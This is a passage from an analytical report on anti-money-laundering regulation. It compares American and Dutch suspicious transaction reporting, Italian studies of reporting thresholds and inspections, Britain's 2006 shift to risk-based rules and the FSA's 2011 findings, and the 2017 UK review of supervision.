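The American reform kept the $10,000 cash reporting rule and added a duty to report suspicious activity, which relied on judgement. American businesses filed more than 37 million reports under the cash rule between 2004 and 2006. Suspicious activity reports covered suspected laundering above $5,000 and also other crimes, including fraud by a bank's own staff.

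Dutch firms had to report "unusual" transactions. A public body, the financial intelligence unit, then decided which were suspicious, whereas American banks had to decide this themselves. Before 2005, fixed criteria such as the size of a payment determined what was unusual. A new list that year kept some fixed criteria and added a general one, which required firms to report any transaction they had reason to think was connected with laundering or terrorist financing. Government agencies drew up the list with trade associations representing the firms that would have to use it. After that, the two countries' reporting duties were similar, despite the different terms.

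When Unger and van Waarden compared the results, they left out Dutch money transfers, because money transfer companies had to report every transfer above €2,000 and most of these would have been too small to be reported in the United States.

| | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Reports counted | Suspicious activity reports from banks and other deposit-taking institutions | Unusual transaction reports from all sectors except money transfers |
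| Change in number | 163,000 (2000) to 649,000 (2007) | 50,631 (2005) to 25,093 (2007) |
| Reports per million inhabitants, 2007 | 2,152 | 1,532 |
| Fines for failing to report | $24 million to $80 million in four prominent cases | Maximum €150,000 |
| Laundering convictions per million inhabitants a year | About 3 (2005, federal courts) | About 15 (2002 to 2007) |

Dutch banks also seem to have chosen well which transactions to report. They filed 5,900 reports in 2007, and the intelligence unit judged 2,848 of them, or 48%, to be suspicious. The United States has no equivalent percentage. However, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which receives American reports, warned in 2005 of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions to stay out of trouble "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

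Fines in the United States after the 2001 attacks gave banks a motive to report. Riggs Bank paid $25 million, Arab Bank $24 million, AmSouth Bank $50 million and the Dutch bank ABN AMRO $80 million. In the Netherlands, 371 offences against the reporting, identification and sanctions laws reached the public prosecutor between 2002 and 2007. In three-quarters of these cases, the prosecutor directly set a fine of between €175 and €11,250. Unger and van Waarden describe the chance of a Dutch firm being fined for not reporting as "almost nil".

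Dutch convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007, while the American rate declined. Unger and van Waarden therefore concluded that the Dutch got fewer and better reports, and that the low Dutch fines supported Takáts's argument.

### Other explanations for the gap

Fines plausibly affected the number of reports, but several other things changed too. When the Netherlands introduced its general criterion in 2005, it also raised the fixed threshold for banks from €10,000 to €15,000. Some of the reports that disappeared must have been on payments between those sums, and the higher threshold would have removed them even if bankers had used no judgement. After the reform, 94% of the banks' reports were based on the general criterion and very few on the fixed criteria. Without the figure for earlier years, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the higher threshold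 and how much from bankers' restraint.

Dealers in expensive goods such as cars, ships and diamonds, rather than banks, filed most of the Dutch reports in 2007 (14,106 of 25,093), and the intelligence unit judged only 7% of the dealers' reports suspicious. The total also included 1,347 reports from government bodies such as customs. Counting only bank reports widens the gap in 2007, to about 360 per million people in the Netherlands against 2,152 in the United States, but does not show whether Dutch banks had cut back on reporting. The trend reverses when money transfers are included. All Dutch reports together rose from 172,873 in 2006 to 214,040 in 2007, because the central bank had licensed two large transfer companies, Western Union and MoneyGram, and brought them under the duty to report.

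The American increase had more than one cause as well. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Bank Secrecy Act* that regulators, police and banks attributed it mainly to automated monitoring, which flags far more unusual activity than staff can find by hand, and to a number of public enforcement actions. Software fits the inequality too, because it lowers the cost of each report, but it would have raised the numbers even without heavier fines. The law also became broader. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a research organisation in Washington, found in *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look* that filings after the Patriot Act were 55% above their earlier trend. Filings kept rising and reached about 732,000 in 2008, according to GAO.

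The timing of Takáts's own evidence is a problem for his argument. American prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, which he reads as a sign of dilution. But the decline began before FinCEN levied its first fines for neglected reports in 2002. Those fines totaled $0.1 million and reached $24.5 million only in 2003. Total fines had risen sixfold between 1996 and 2001, but that figure includes fines on individuals and on firms other than banks. The growing number of reports may still have been wasting investigators' time, but a graph of two national totals over eight years cannot establish it.

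The conviction rates are the weakest part of the comparison. The American figure covers only federal courts, though this may not matter much, because Unger and van Waarden mention prison surveys suggesting that state courts convict few people of laundering. The Dutch figure of 15 seems slightly high, because 1,200 convictions from 2002 to 2007 come to about 12 per million a year, which would still be four times the American rate. A larger doubt is whether the convictions had much to do with banks' reports. The Netherlands made laundering a separate offence only in 2001, and convictions for a new offence usually rise as prosecutors learn to use it. A case that ended in 2007 may also have begun with a report from before the 2005 reform.

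The 48% figure depends partly on the intelligence unit, which could match a bank's report against police files, tax and social security records and the company register. It might therefore notice that the buyer of expensive jewellery had declared almost no income, which a bank could not have known. Unger and van Waarden regard this access as the Dutch alternative to a better supervisor, since it gives the government some of the information that the bank's report leaves out. They doubt that people in countries such as Germany or Austria would accept the loss of privacy.

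Dutch fines were also so low that it is hard to explain with the crying-wolf model why Dutch banks reported anything. In the illustration above, a bank facing a fine of €11,250 would not bother to monitor payments. Dutch banks did monitor them and sent reports that the authorities valued. They may have cared about their reputation or their relations with regulators, or thought it right to help. A government that assumed banks respond only to fines would have set much higher ones.

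Unger and van Waarden attribute the difference to the two legal systems. Americans sue more readily than the Dutch, their regulators punish more severely and outcomes are harder to predict, so companies follow the letter of the rules and keep proof that they did. In 2005 the United States had 373 lawyers for every 100,000 people and the Netherlands had 84. Dutch inspectors traditionally advised and warned before they punished, and judges often reduced a penalty if the offender promised to improve. Unger and van Waarden doubt that the United States could simply adopt lower fines, as Takáts wanted, because heavy punishment is part of how its legal system works.

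They also expected courts to turn vague duties back into detailed rules sooner in a legal system like the American one. Food safety regulation there had already become more detailed. Regulators began with a risk-based method that asked producers to concentrate on the points where contamination was likely, and thirty years later it filled 123 pages of standard procedures. The procedures are officially recommendations, but courts refer to them.

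The United States had both heavier fines and more combative courts than the Netherlands, so comparing only these two countries cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of legal culture. The heavy penalties that Dutch banks faced from 2018 offer a better test, because the fines changed while the courts and legal customs stayed largely the same.

### Later tests in Italy

Italy has produced the most detailed tests of the model. Reports there grew from 840 in 1997 to 12,169 in 2007, but few of them produced results. Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro calculated that the national anti-mafia investigators used an average of 3.1% of the reports filed between 1997 and 2006, though other police forces may have used some of the rest. Simple dilution does not explain why regions that filed more reports tended to have a higher share of useful ones. Perhaps those regions had more organised crime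 to report.

Italy introduced the risk-based approach in 2009. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) examines how much evidence banks required over the next four years before filing a report, and whether that threshold changed. A lower threshold means more false alarms and fewer missed cases. In the paper's model, the threshold that best deters launderers is usually different from the one that produces the fewest mistakes, so a country may have to accept some useless reports to deter them.

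The bar for reporting could not be observed directly, so it was estimated by comparing the number of reports in each province with the number of crimes that generate dirty money, such as drug trafficking and fraud. On this measure, the bar fell every year from 2009 to 2012. But the estimate is itself built from the number of reports, so it is hardly surprising that reports rose wherever the estimated bar fell.

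The intelligence unit's records give more independent evidence. The unit dismissed 7.5% of the laundering reports it analysed in 2008, the year before the reform, and 20.7% in 2009. The rate then fell to 13.1% in 2010 and 4% in 2011, but the 2011 figure is misleadingly low because the unit had not yet analysed more than a third of the reports it received that year. By 2012 it had nearly caught up, and it dismissed 5.4%. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute the improvement to the unit's new computer system. The unit also increased its staff from 97 to 121 between 2009 and 2012. The researchers infer from their model that banks missed fewer laundering cases after the reform, since nobody has a count of missed cases.

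Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, studied a different kind of pressure, inspections. They compared changes in reporting at banks that Italian authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with changes at banks that had no inspection. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all banks alike, such as a new law or a recession. Inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, including more high-risk reports, so they were not simply adding low-quality ones.

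The effect came mainly from inspections that led to action against the bank, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a proposed fine. Inspections that ended without action made much less difference. There were too few cases to compare letters with fines. All four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy or its intelligence unit, which carried out the inspections, so they were assessing their own employer's work. However, they had data that outsiders could not have obtained.

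These findings are consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts better information when a government raises the pressure from a low level. They suggest that Italian banks in 2012 had not reached the point where more pressure does harm. An Italian letter of reprimand is much milder than an $80 million fine, and the study cannot show how Italian banks would have responded to one.

The Italian computer system and the Dutch unit's access to tax and police files also weaken the model's assumption that extra reports hide the useful ones. That happens only if the authorities cannot tell the reports apart, and both countries found ways to sort them. A government that receives too many reports can therefore invest in analysis as well as reduce its fines. Better sorting does not spare customers from repeated requests for copies of their passports, because banks collect those copies for inspectors.

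## Britain drops its detailed rules, 2006 to 2011

In the early 2000s, people opening a bank account in Britain usually had to prove their name and address, typically with a passport and a recent utility bill. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks, insurers and investment firms until 2013, came to think that such checks were not worth their cost. In 2006 it repealed its own money laundering rules, replaced them with a short duty on senior managers, and left the detail to industry guidance. Five years later it published a review of how 27 banking groups handled their riskiest customers. Three quarters of the groups had not properly established where those customers' wealth came from.

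### What firms had to do before 2006

The government's Money Laundering Regulations 1993 had required British firms to check their customers since April 1994. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 then made reducing financial crime one of the FSA's objectives, and the FSA wrote further rules, the Money Laundering Sourcebook.

The Sourcebook required a firm to take "reasonable steps" to find out who its client was, by obtaining enough evidence to show that he was who he claimed to be. If the client did not supply the evidence, the firm normally had to stop acting for him. Firms could skip the check for one-off transactions below €15,000 and for small life insurance policies, unless the staff involved suspected laundering.

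Other requirements left less to judgement. Every firm had to appoint a money laundering reporting officer, who received staff's suspicions and decided whether to pass them to the authorities. At least once a year, the officer had to give senior management a report that included the number of suspicions staff had raised. The firm was expected to train nearly all relevant staff every 24 months, and it had to keep evidence of a client's identity for five years after the client left. The FSA gave some of these details legal effect. For example, whether a firm met the 24-month cycle counted as evidence of whether it had taken reasonable care over training.

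The practice of asking customers for a utility bill came from industry guidance, not the Sourcebook. The FSA's summary for small firms described its rules as "high level" and referred firms to guidance notes from the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG), an industry body, for practical detail on identifying customers. The notes called for checks on both name and address. The old British regime therefore combined general duties, a few precise rules, and detailed guidance that firms treated much like rules.

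The FSA tried to protect people who lacked the usual papers. A firm could accept a letter from someone in a responsible position who knew the client, such as a doctor, teacher, hostel manager or social worker, if it recorded its reasons. South Africa dealt with the same problem by setting limits on the account, whereas the FSA relied on the judgement of the firm's staff.

### Why FSA thought the rules wasteful

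The Sourcebook largely repeated what the government's regulations already required. Ryder (2008), in *The Financial Services Authority and Money Laundering*, questioned why it existed, since it added another layer to a complicated area of law and burdened small firms with a "one size fits all" approach. He also cited a 60% rise in firms' compliance costs after FSA introduced its regime. FSA's rules cannot account for the whole increase, because Parliament passed a major new law on the proceeds of crime in 2002 and the government replaced the regulations in 2003.

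The FSA had already considered and rejected an expensive requirement for firms to go back and identify all their existing customers. It dropped the idea after the accounting firm PwC analysed the costs and benefits. A trade body for financial advisers, which had lobbied against the plan, welcomed the decision in MPA's *FSA's Current Customer Review*.

The argument for repeal was about where firms spent their effort. According to Finextra's *FSA to streamline anti-money laundering requirements*, the FSA wanted to give firms more flexibility and make senior management more responsible, and it reported "overwhelming support" from the industry. The industry stood to save money, so its support is weak evidence that the change would catch more criminals. In its business plan for that year, the FSA rejected rigid requirements with "17 boxes to tick", according to the Birmingham Post.

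Philip Robinson, who led the FSA's work on financial crime, was the main public defender of the change. In *The risk-based approach to AML*, he argued that Britain had long needed a better balance between costs and benefits. Firms would still identify and monitor customers, train staff and report suspicions, but could arrange this work to get better results at a more reasonable cost. MPA's *FSA to streamline money laundering rules for firms* quoted him denying that the FSA was "going soft on money laundering".

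### A short duty and an industry handbook

In August 2006 the FSA replaced the Sourcebook with a few general requirements. A firm had to have systems to identify, assess, monitor and manage its money laundering risk, which had to be comprehensive and proportionate to the nature, scale and complexity of its business. It had to review these systems regularly and give a director or senior manager overall responsibility for them. The reporting officer still had to report to senior management every year.

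Although the change relaxed the rules, directors now clearly bore the final responsibility, as CFO's *FSA scrubs laundering rules* pointed out. Louise Delahunty, a lawyer, expected uncertainty over how firms should divide the work between senior management and the reporting officer.

JMLSG had published its revised guidance that February, after receiving more than 100 letters of comment. The new version was about as long as the old one, so firms had to deal with almost as much written material as before. Its best-known change was that one government document with a photograph, such as a passport or driving licence, would now be enough to check most people's identity. JMLSG (2006) argued that firms could then concentrate on the "big fish" and trouble ordinary customers less. It also preferred to write the guidance itself because a regulator's rules are hard to change when the industry changes.

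Firms did not have to follow the guidance, but FSA considered whether they had done so when deciding if they had broken its rules. A firm could use other procedures if it could show FSA or a court that they met its legal obligations equally well. A Treasury minister also had to approve the guidance.

If a small building society accepts a university card as proof of identity from students, it has to show that the card is as good as a passport. If it asks for a passport, as the guidance suggests, it has little to explain. Following the guidance is therefore cheaper and safer, even when the firm's own idea is sensible. The South African banks that admired this arrangement wanted the same protection. In Kaplow's terms, the guidance was close to a rule because a firm could look up an acceptable answer before it acted.

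The FSA's supervision became risk-based before firms' duties did. From 1997 the FSA planned to concentrate on the riskiest firms and markets. In money laundering control, it would keep in continuous contact with high-risk firms and have only a remote relationship with low-risk ones.

### The 2007 Regulations

The government put the risk-based approach into law on 15 December 2007, six months after FATF published its first guidance on the subject. *The Money Laundering Regulations 2007* implemented a European directive and applied to lawyers, accountants, estate agents and casinos as well as banks. Firms had to carry out customer due diligence, including finding out who ultimately owned or controlled a corporate customer. They had to decide the extent of these measures "on a risk-sensitive basis" and be able to show their supervisor that it was appropriate to the risk.

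The duty to demonstrate meant that a firm had to be able to justify its checks. A bank that did light checks on a florist, for example, was in a weak position if it had a good reason but had not recorded it.

The Regulations gave firms more freedom to increase their checks than to reduce them. Simplified due diligence was available only for a closed list of customers and products, including regulated financial institutions, companies listed on certain stock markets, British public authorities, small life insurance policies and child trust funds. For a low-risk customer not on the list, such as a village cricket club, a bank could only reduce the extent of the ordinary checks. Enhanced due diligence applied to three named situations and to any other that could by its nature present a higher risk.

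The named situations were a customer who was not physically present, a bank from outside the European Economic Area that wanted to make payments through a British bank, and a politically exposed person. A politically exposed person is somebody who holds or recently held a prominent public position, or a close relative or associate of somebody who does or did. In 2007 the term covered only positions outside Britain. The fear is that such people may be laundering bribes or stolen public money. For politically exposed customers, the bank had to get senior management's approval, take adequate measures to establish the source of their wealth and of the funds they would use, and monitor them more closely.

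### Early results

The FSA looked at private banks first because wealthy international clients are a high risk. Its staff visited several in December 2006 and January 2007. The FSA's *Review of private banks’ anti-money laundering systems and controls* (2007) found that the new guidance had changed little, because these banks had been moving towards a risk-based approach for some time. The FSA thought the guidance had made them more confident in their own judgement and had not lowered their standards.

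The FSA warned that without clear internal guidelines, staff would apply due diligence inconsistently and "with too much subjectivity". It also found that banks with standard forms were better placed to record information consistently and could spot exceptions more easily. It wanted staff to analyse the "story" behind each client and write it down, rather than do more form-filling for its own sake.

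The FSA began a broader review in June 2007, visiting 43 firms and surveying about 90 small ones. Its *Review of firms’ implementation of a risk-based approach to anti-money laundering (AML)* (2008) contains the best evidence for the reform. One large retail bank began asking most customers for a single identity document and took larger samples in the areas and branches most exposed to fraud. It estimated the gain at £10 million a year, moved staff to monitoring commercial customers' payments, and saw no material change in fraud. This is the reallocation Robinson had promised, but the evidence is one bank's own account.

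Most other firms made less use of their freedom. Another large bank kept asking for two documents, partly to prevent fraud and partly so that it could later sell the customer other products without asking again. Medium-sized and small firms generally did the same. A mortgage broker told the FSA that the reform had made his business harder, because each lender had assessed its own risks and they had reached different conclusions. He now collected enough documents at the start to satisfy several lenders, in case the customer had to switch, so customers had more paperwork even though each lender's policy may have been reasonable.

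The FSA also found early signs that some firms were assessing client risk poorly. A small firm rated all its clients low or medium risk, although most were based in Eastern Europe, North Africa and the Middle East. Another firm had a procedure for rating each client, but its files contained no evidence that anyone had followed it.

### The 2011 review

From May 2010, FSA staff examined high-risk banking directly, making 35 visits to 27 banking groups in Britain, eight of them major banks and 19 medium-sized or small. *Banks’ management of high money-laundering risk situations* (2011) explains that the FSA chose banks because their products or customers carried high risks, not because of existing concerns about their controls. The FSA considered the sample representative of banks with such customers.

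The FSA collected each bank's policies, risk assessments, committee minutes and training records before the visit. Its staff interviewed the reporting officer, the relationship managers for high-risk customers, and the people who processed international payments. They also read a sample of high-risk customers' files to see how well the bank had checked each customer at the start of the relationship and afterwards. In the 2007 review of private banks, they had relied on interviews, written policies, training material and recent suspicious activity reports. The later findings may have been so much worse because staff read customer files.

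| What FSA found | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Took inadequate measures to establish that the customer's wealth and funds were legitimate | Three quarters |
| Did nothing to verify the information they had on wealth or funds | Nearly three quarters |
| Applied no meaningful enhanced due diligence in higher-risk situations | Over half |
| Failed to review high-risk relationships regularly | Nearly half |
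| Lacked effective measures to identify politically exposed persons | More than a third |
| Dismissed serious allegations about customers without adequate review | About a third |
| Often waved away adverse information as political slurs, or ignored it | Nearly a quarter |

Some banks had accepted "money left over from shopping trips to the UK" as an explanation of a customer's wealth. A quarter of the banks stopped asking about wealth at the first obstacle, for instance when a customer said that his English was not good enough to explain. At one branch of a foreign bank, a compliance officer in London asked a relationship manager abroad about corruption allegations. The manager replied that he did not know where the customer's funds came from but that "they are definitely hers", and the London staff did not ask further.

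One large bank told the FSA that it could find nothing adverse about a customer with close links to the political and military elite of an oil-rich country, but the first result of a Google search linked the customer to serious and credible allegations of corruption. At a small foreign bank, a restaurant owner opened a savings account that was supposed to receive £20,000 to £30,000 from the business. Less than three months later £150,000 arrived, and more than £3 million followed over three years, but nobody at the bank asked why.

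The table gives shares of banks, so it does not show what proportion of high-risk customers were not properly checked. FSA gave such a figure for one private bank in a major group, where its staff read more than 100 files on high-risk customers and found that about 25% had seriously deficient identity documents or none. The banks also knew that FSA was coming. Three added relevant information to their files for the first time shortly before the visit, and another moved many customers from low to high risk one month before. Unannounced visits would probably have found more failures.

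### How far discretion was to blame

The banks in this review plainly did too little where the risk was highest. The FSA found that some used their freedom to rate customers to avoid enhanced due diligence on much of their business, sometimes openly, by giving low scores to high-risk factors. One rated several higher-risk countries as low risk because it had "lots of dealings" with them. Another used a scoring method that rated hardly any customers as high risk. At a major bank's private wealth arm, staff had ticked "low" for almost every politically exposed person in a large selection of files, including some with serious corruption allegations. A fixed list of high-risk countries and public offices would have prevented part of this.

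The motive was usually money. At more than a quarter of the banks, relationship managers seemed too close to their customers to judge them objectively, and many earned their bonuses mainly from profit and new business. One British branch of a foreign bank charged managers' units for intelligence reports on prospective customers, and the managers often chose not to order them. At about a third of the banks, staff often discounted serious allegations if criminal charges were unlikely. This fits Takáts's model, in which a bank makes less effort when it is less likely to be caught. Many of these banks were judging the risk of a scandal or penalty to themselves instead of the risk that the money was criminal.

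The review also contains a rough comparison between rules and discretion at the same banks. A separate European regulation required every international transfer to carry the payer's name, address and account number, with some exceptions, and the FSA had no major concerns about compliance with it. Most banks also identified their customers and verified their identities. They did worst where they had to ask awkward questions and judge the answers. But the comparison overstates the advantage of rules, because a computer can add an address to a payment and doing so doesn't risk losing a rich client.

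Several facts count against blaming the 2006 reform. The law required banks to establish a politically exposed person's source of wealth. A bank had discretion over what counted as adequate, but it broke the law if it left the question blank. The Sourcebook would not have helped much either, because it contained no special duty for politically exposed persons and did not require firms to find out where anyone's wealth came from. The FSA also told firms that they did not have to collect more information about their clients than they normally did.

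Some of the failures also predated the reform. In March 2001 the FSA reported on British banks that held accounts linked to Sani Abacha, the former military ruler of Nigeria. Ten years later it acknowledged that a number of the weaknesses it was finding were the same or similar, despite the changes in law and regulation. Without comparable figures from 2001, nobody can tell whether discretion made the weaknesses better or worse.

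Some banks exercised judgement well. Most major banks commissioned intelligence reports when their existing information raised concerns, and some always did so for customers connected with certain countries. Several small banks had good risk assessments and looked at transactions every day. Other banks continued tick-box compliance even without the Sourcebook. At several smaller banks, due diligence on foreign banks consisted of collecting papers that nobody seemed to assess, and staff copied old reviews into new ones year after year.

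### A comparison with Denmark

Anna Simonova, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, studied these problems in a doctoral thesis comparing the British and Danish regimes. In *The risk-based approach to anti-money laundering*, Simonova (2011) argued that a firm with inadequate risk-based controls should worry more about its integrity than its legal liability. The FSA found nearly the opposite attitude in banks that accepted dubious customers as long as the immediate regulatory and reputational danger looked small.

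She wanted firms to have more guidance, but did not recommend a return to fixed rules. She pointed to a Dutch central bank manual that listed very specific criteria for assessing a broad range of risks, and suggested that international bodies and individual firms could draw on it. She also thought national financial intelligence units were better placed than others to educate firms, because they see suspicious activity reports and other intelligence. With this help, banks would still make their own decisions, but would find it harder to justify ones made for convenience.

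Simonova also argued that governments should consider money laundering in other areas of law, such as the immigration rules for wealthy people. The FSA's review found that some banks disregarded allegations against customers because the customers held British investment visas. But the government granted those visas based on money held in regulated financial institutions anywhere in the world, without testing the customer's integrity. These banks were therefore accepting money because another institution had already accepted it.

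Simonova's work compares legal regimes, so it cannot show whether Danish banks checked their riskiest customers better than British banks did.

### Penalties and new guidance

The FSA referred two banks for enforcement after the review. In 2012 it fined Coutts, a private bank, £8.75 million for failing to take reasonable care over its controls on high-risk customers, including politically exposed persons. RPC's *FSA delivers on AML promise* (2012) traces the case to the FSA's visit in October 2010.

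The FSA also began to write more detail itself. The 2011 review ended with proposed guidance that gave examples of good and poor practice, which the FSA expected firms to take into account. Good practice included basing relationship managers' pay on more than profit. Poor practice included charging business units for intelligence reports and ignoring an allegation because the customer had an investment visa. These examples are more specific than most of the Sourcebook was, and they concern judgement about customers rather than training cycles and annual reports.

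The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which replaced the FSA in 2013, still has a handbook chapter based on the FSA's 2011 review, *Banks' management of high money-laundering risk situations*. British banks therefore had the regulator's examples to follow as well as the industry's guidance. Firms later complained to a government review about guidance and inspectors.

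## The 2017 British review of anti-money-laundering supervision

In August 2015 the British government began asking banks, lawyers, accountants and other businesses what was wrong with the way supervisors enforced the money laundering law. They described tick-box inspections, conflicting expectations, and firms that did more than the law required because they feared blame. The government published the answers in March 2017 in its Cutting Red Tape series. The review is the fullest official record of these three alleged failures, but it consists almost entirely of what people told officials.

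### How officials gathered the evidence

The review covered how supervisors applied the law. It did not reconsider the risk-based approach itself, which the government treated as settled international policy, or cover suspicious activity reports, which the Home Office was reforming separately.

The review collected evidence through meetings, phone calls, written submissions and comments on a website. The UK government's annexes to the review list about 80 participants in meetings and calls, and 26 people and organisations that wrote in. Most were banks, insurers, financial technology firms, trade bodies or supervisors. Two anti-corruption groups, Global Witness and Transparency International, took part, but the annexes list no police force or prosecutor.

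About 293,000 businesses had duties under the regulations, and 99% of them were small or medium-sized. The officials did not sample these businesses or count how many had each problem, so when they wrote that "many" firms had made a complaint, they might have meant a dozen or several thousand. They made no recommendations, and invited the regulators and government departments concerned to respond.

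### What inspectors looked at

British law expected each firm to assess its own risks and take responsibility for the result. Businesses told the review team that many supervisors still prescribed in detail how a firm should show that it complied. Some inspection teams took a "tick-box" approach and did not consider whether a firm's controls suited its business.

Some financial firms said that relatively junior FCA inspectors did not understand the business well enough, or lacked the authority, to judge a bank's procedures. The inspectors therefore concentrated on whatever they could easily measure, or compared the bank's policies with others they had seen. This explanation is plausible because a risk-based duty is much harder to inspect than a rule.

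One company said that an FCA inspector had required it to adopt a system used by another company with an entirely different business model. It thought the system would be ineffective but felt "safer" doing as it was told. The FCA told the review team that it would welcome a discussion with any firm that found its advice unsuitable, but some firms did not believe this.

Many firms felt obliged to spend more on identity checks than they thought sensible, although they expected to catch more criminals by monitoring payments. The regulations did not require paper documents, but guidance and inspectors emphasised them. One company formation agent, a business that sets up companies for other people, kept all its due diligence records on paper at high cost, without knowing whether it had to. At another business, one of the twelve employees worked full time on customer due diligence.

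Firms also wanted checklists. Some hired consultants to help them with the rules, and often asked for a ready-made set of controls instead of assessing how much risk they faced. A small firm may have found this cheaper than developing its own judgement, and a consultant's checklist is easy to show to an inspector.

Technology firms complained about JMLSG's guidance, which defined identity as a name, a date of birth and an address. This definition went beyond the regulations, and other supervisors copied it. The firms wanted to use information such as the customer's device, location and pattern of payments, which they considered harder to fake. Some of them sold identity-checking software and stood to gain from the change.

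### Twenty-six supervisors

Britain had more anti-money-laundering supervisors than any other member of the European Union. The annexes list 27, and the review team counted 26 of them as active. The FCA supervised banks and other financial firms. HMRC, the tax authority, supervised estate agents, money transfer companies and dealers in expensive goods, and the Gambling Commission supervised casinos. Most of the others were professional bodies that supervised their own members. They included the Law Society, several accountancy institutes, and the Faculty Office of the Archbishop of Canterbury, which oversees notaries.

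All of them could issue guidance on what the same law required. JMLSG's guidance ran to 481 pages in three parts. The annexes list 21 guidance documents totalling 1,720 pages and mention more than ten other volumes.

A firm normally had only one supervisor, but some saw reason to know other bodies' guidance too. Insurance companies told the review team that they kept up with guidance from HMRC, the FCA and JMLSG to understand the requirements on their customers. Accountants, lawyers and estate agents thought they should know the first part of JMLSG's guidance as well as their own supervisor's, although JMLSG wrote it for the financial industry.

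Banks had a single supervisor but still had to reconcile JMLSG's guidance with the FCA's own guide to financial crime. One high street bank called the combination "simply confusing". The bank also said that most institutions felt they had to apply the FCA's good practice, even though the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, had not approved it for use in court.

The guidance distinguished legal requirements from suggestions, but firms often followed both. A financial trade association said that firms had to take account of the FCA's published reviews, even those about other parts of the industry. A mortgage lender might therefore read the FCA's criticisms of private banks and change its own procedures to be safe. In this way, the examples of good and poor practice that followed the 2011 review of high-risk customers could unintentionally become rules.

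The Treasury approved most other guidance, and some supervisors waited more than a year for a decision. Treasury officials mainly checked that the text complied with the regulations. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the documents together were consistent or usable.

The UK government's *Call for information* on the supervisory system, which ran alongside the review, cited an October 2015 national risk assessment that found supervision inconsistent. Supervisors had developed their methods of assessing risk largely independently, so two of them could reach materially different views of the same type of business. Some could impose unlimited fines, while others had a maximum as low as £2,500. In some sectors, a person struck off by one supervisor could carry on by registering with another.

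Firms complained that inconsistent supervision gave them too much to read and too many expectations to meet. The government also worried that some supervisors were too lenient, and that professional bodies might hesitate to punish the members who funded them. Merging supervisors could deal with both problems, but a firm with a lenient supervisor would probably find the new one stricter.

### Checks made out of fear

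A firm's money laundering reporting officer could be personally liable for failures, and the review team suggested that this might make these officers more cautious than necessary. Some financial businesses complained that the way the FCA ran the system encouraged compliance staff to protect themselves instead of fighting crime.

The same fear discouraged firms from sharing checks. The law allowed "reliance", in which one regulated firm uses another's checks on the same customer, but the relying firm was still liable if those checks were deficient. Businesses said the guidance emphasised this liability so strongly that it effectively advised against reliance. Outside finance, firms with different supervisors might also have to make different checks for the same risk. One financial technology firm said, "We probably all over-comply."

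The review's main example is a property buyer who dealt with a solicitor, an accountant, a surveyor, a bank and an estate agent, and went through due diligence five times. One firm might ask for a passport and another for a birth certificate. The money laundering regulations did not cover the surveyor, so the law required at most four of the checks.

The cost to each firm was small. According to HM Treasury's *Post-implementation review of the Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds* (2022), officials preparing new regulations in 2017 assumed that an ordinary check cost between £3 and £15. At those prices, the four extra checks would cost between £12 and £60, plus the buyer's time. No single firm had much reason to save £15 by risking a penalty for somebody else's mistake. Banks in the crying-wolf model make the same calculation when they file too many suspicious activity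 reports.

In another example, a solicitor told the review team about an older client living in care who had no utility bill and had not renewed a passport because there was little prospect of travelling. The solicitor complained that supervisors and guidance were so focused on collecting identity documents that nobody took a pragmatic view of the risk. A gang with a well-forged passport would have passed the identity check more easily. The review team did not record who had insisted on the documents or whether the client eventually got the service.

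The Sourcebook that the FSA repealed in 2006 let banks accept a letter from a doctor or social worker when a customer had no identity papers. It did not cover solicitors, but it shows that a detailed rulebook can include such an exception. A firm that has to devise its own exception may hesitate because it also has to defend it.

Some banks went further and refused whole sectors, such as money transfer companies. They said they feared action by the FCA or foreign regulators, though they also mentioned commercial reasons. HMRC did not give the money transfer companies it supervised any proof that they complied, so a well-run company had difficulty showing a bank that it posed less risk than its competitors.

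### How far to trust the complaints

Businesses save money when supervision becomes lighter, and the officials had specifically asked them for evidence of needless burdens. Anyone satisfied with the system had less reason to respond. Contributors could ask for anonymity, and the review gives only the firms' side of most incidents. For example, the inspector who allegedly imposed another company's system might have remembered the visit differently.

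Some large financial institutions praised the guidance, but they had helped to write it. Small firms found it overwhelming, and some supervisors agreed that it was too long and difficult for their members. Both firms and supervisors praised HMRC's guidance, which had to pass tests of length and readability because it appeared on the government's main website. Some of the confusion therefore came from poor drafting, which an editor could have fixed without changing anyone's legal duties.

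The review also has no earlier figures for comparison, so it cannot show that the risk-based approach caused the faults. British banks were already asking customers for utility bills before the 2006 reform, and inspectors who learned their job then may have continued in the same way. Supervisors were also not responsible for everything that firms disliked. The regulations imposed the liability that discouraged reliance, as the international standard requires.

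The strongest reason for caution is that many firms assessed their risks badly. If a firm has misjudged its customers, an inspector who overrules it may be right. In 2022 HM Treasury found "continuing deficiencies" in how firms of all kinds assessed and understood risk. The figures below come from supervisors' own checks.

| Supervisor | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitors Regulation Authority | Law firms' risk assessments, 2019 | 79% compliant |
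| Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales | 1,725 accountancy firms, 2019 | 277 (16%) needed follow-up, most often over a missing or poorly documented risk assessment |
| Gambling Commission | Casinos' risk assessments, about 2021 | 43% showed good knowledge of the risk-based approach |
| FCA | 30 visits to firms, 2019–20 | 1 compliant, 14 partly, 15 not |
| HMRC | 1,244 rated visits and desk reviews, 2019–20 | 288 compliant, 517 partly, 439 not |

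These figures do not show how common bad practice was in Britain, because 26 of the FCA's 30 visits were to high-risk firms, where it expected to find problems. A tick-box inspector would also notice a missing document. But a firm that has never written a risk assessment would struggle to show that its light checks are based on one. In May 2021, the FCA also wrote to the heads of retail banks about recurring weaknesses, including poor business-wide risk assessments.

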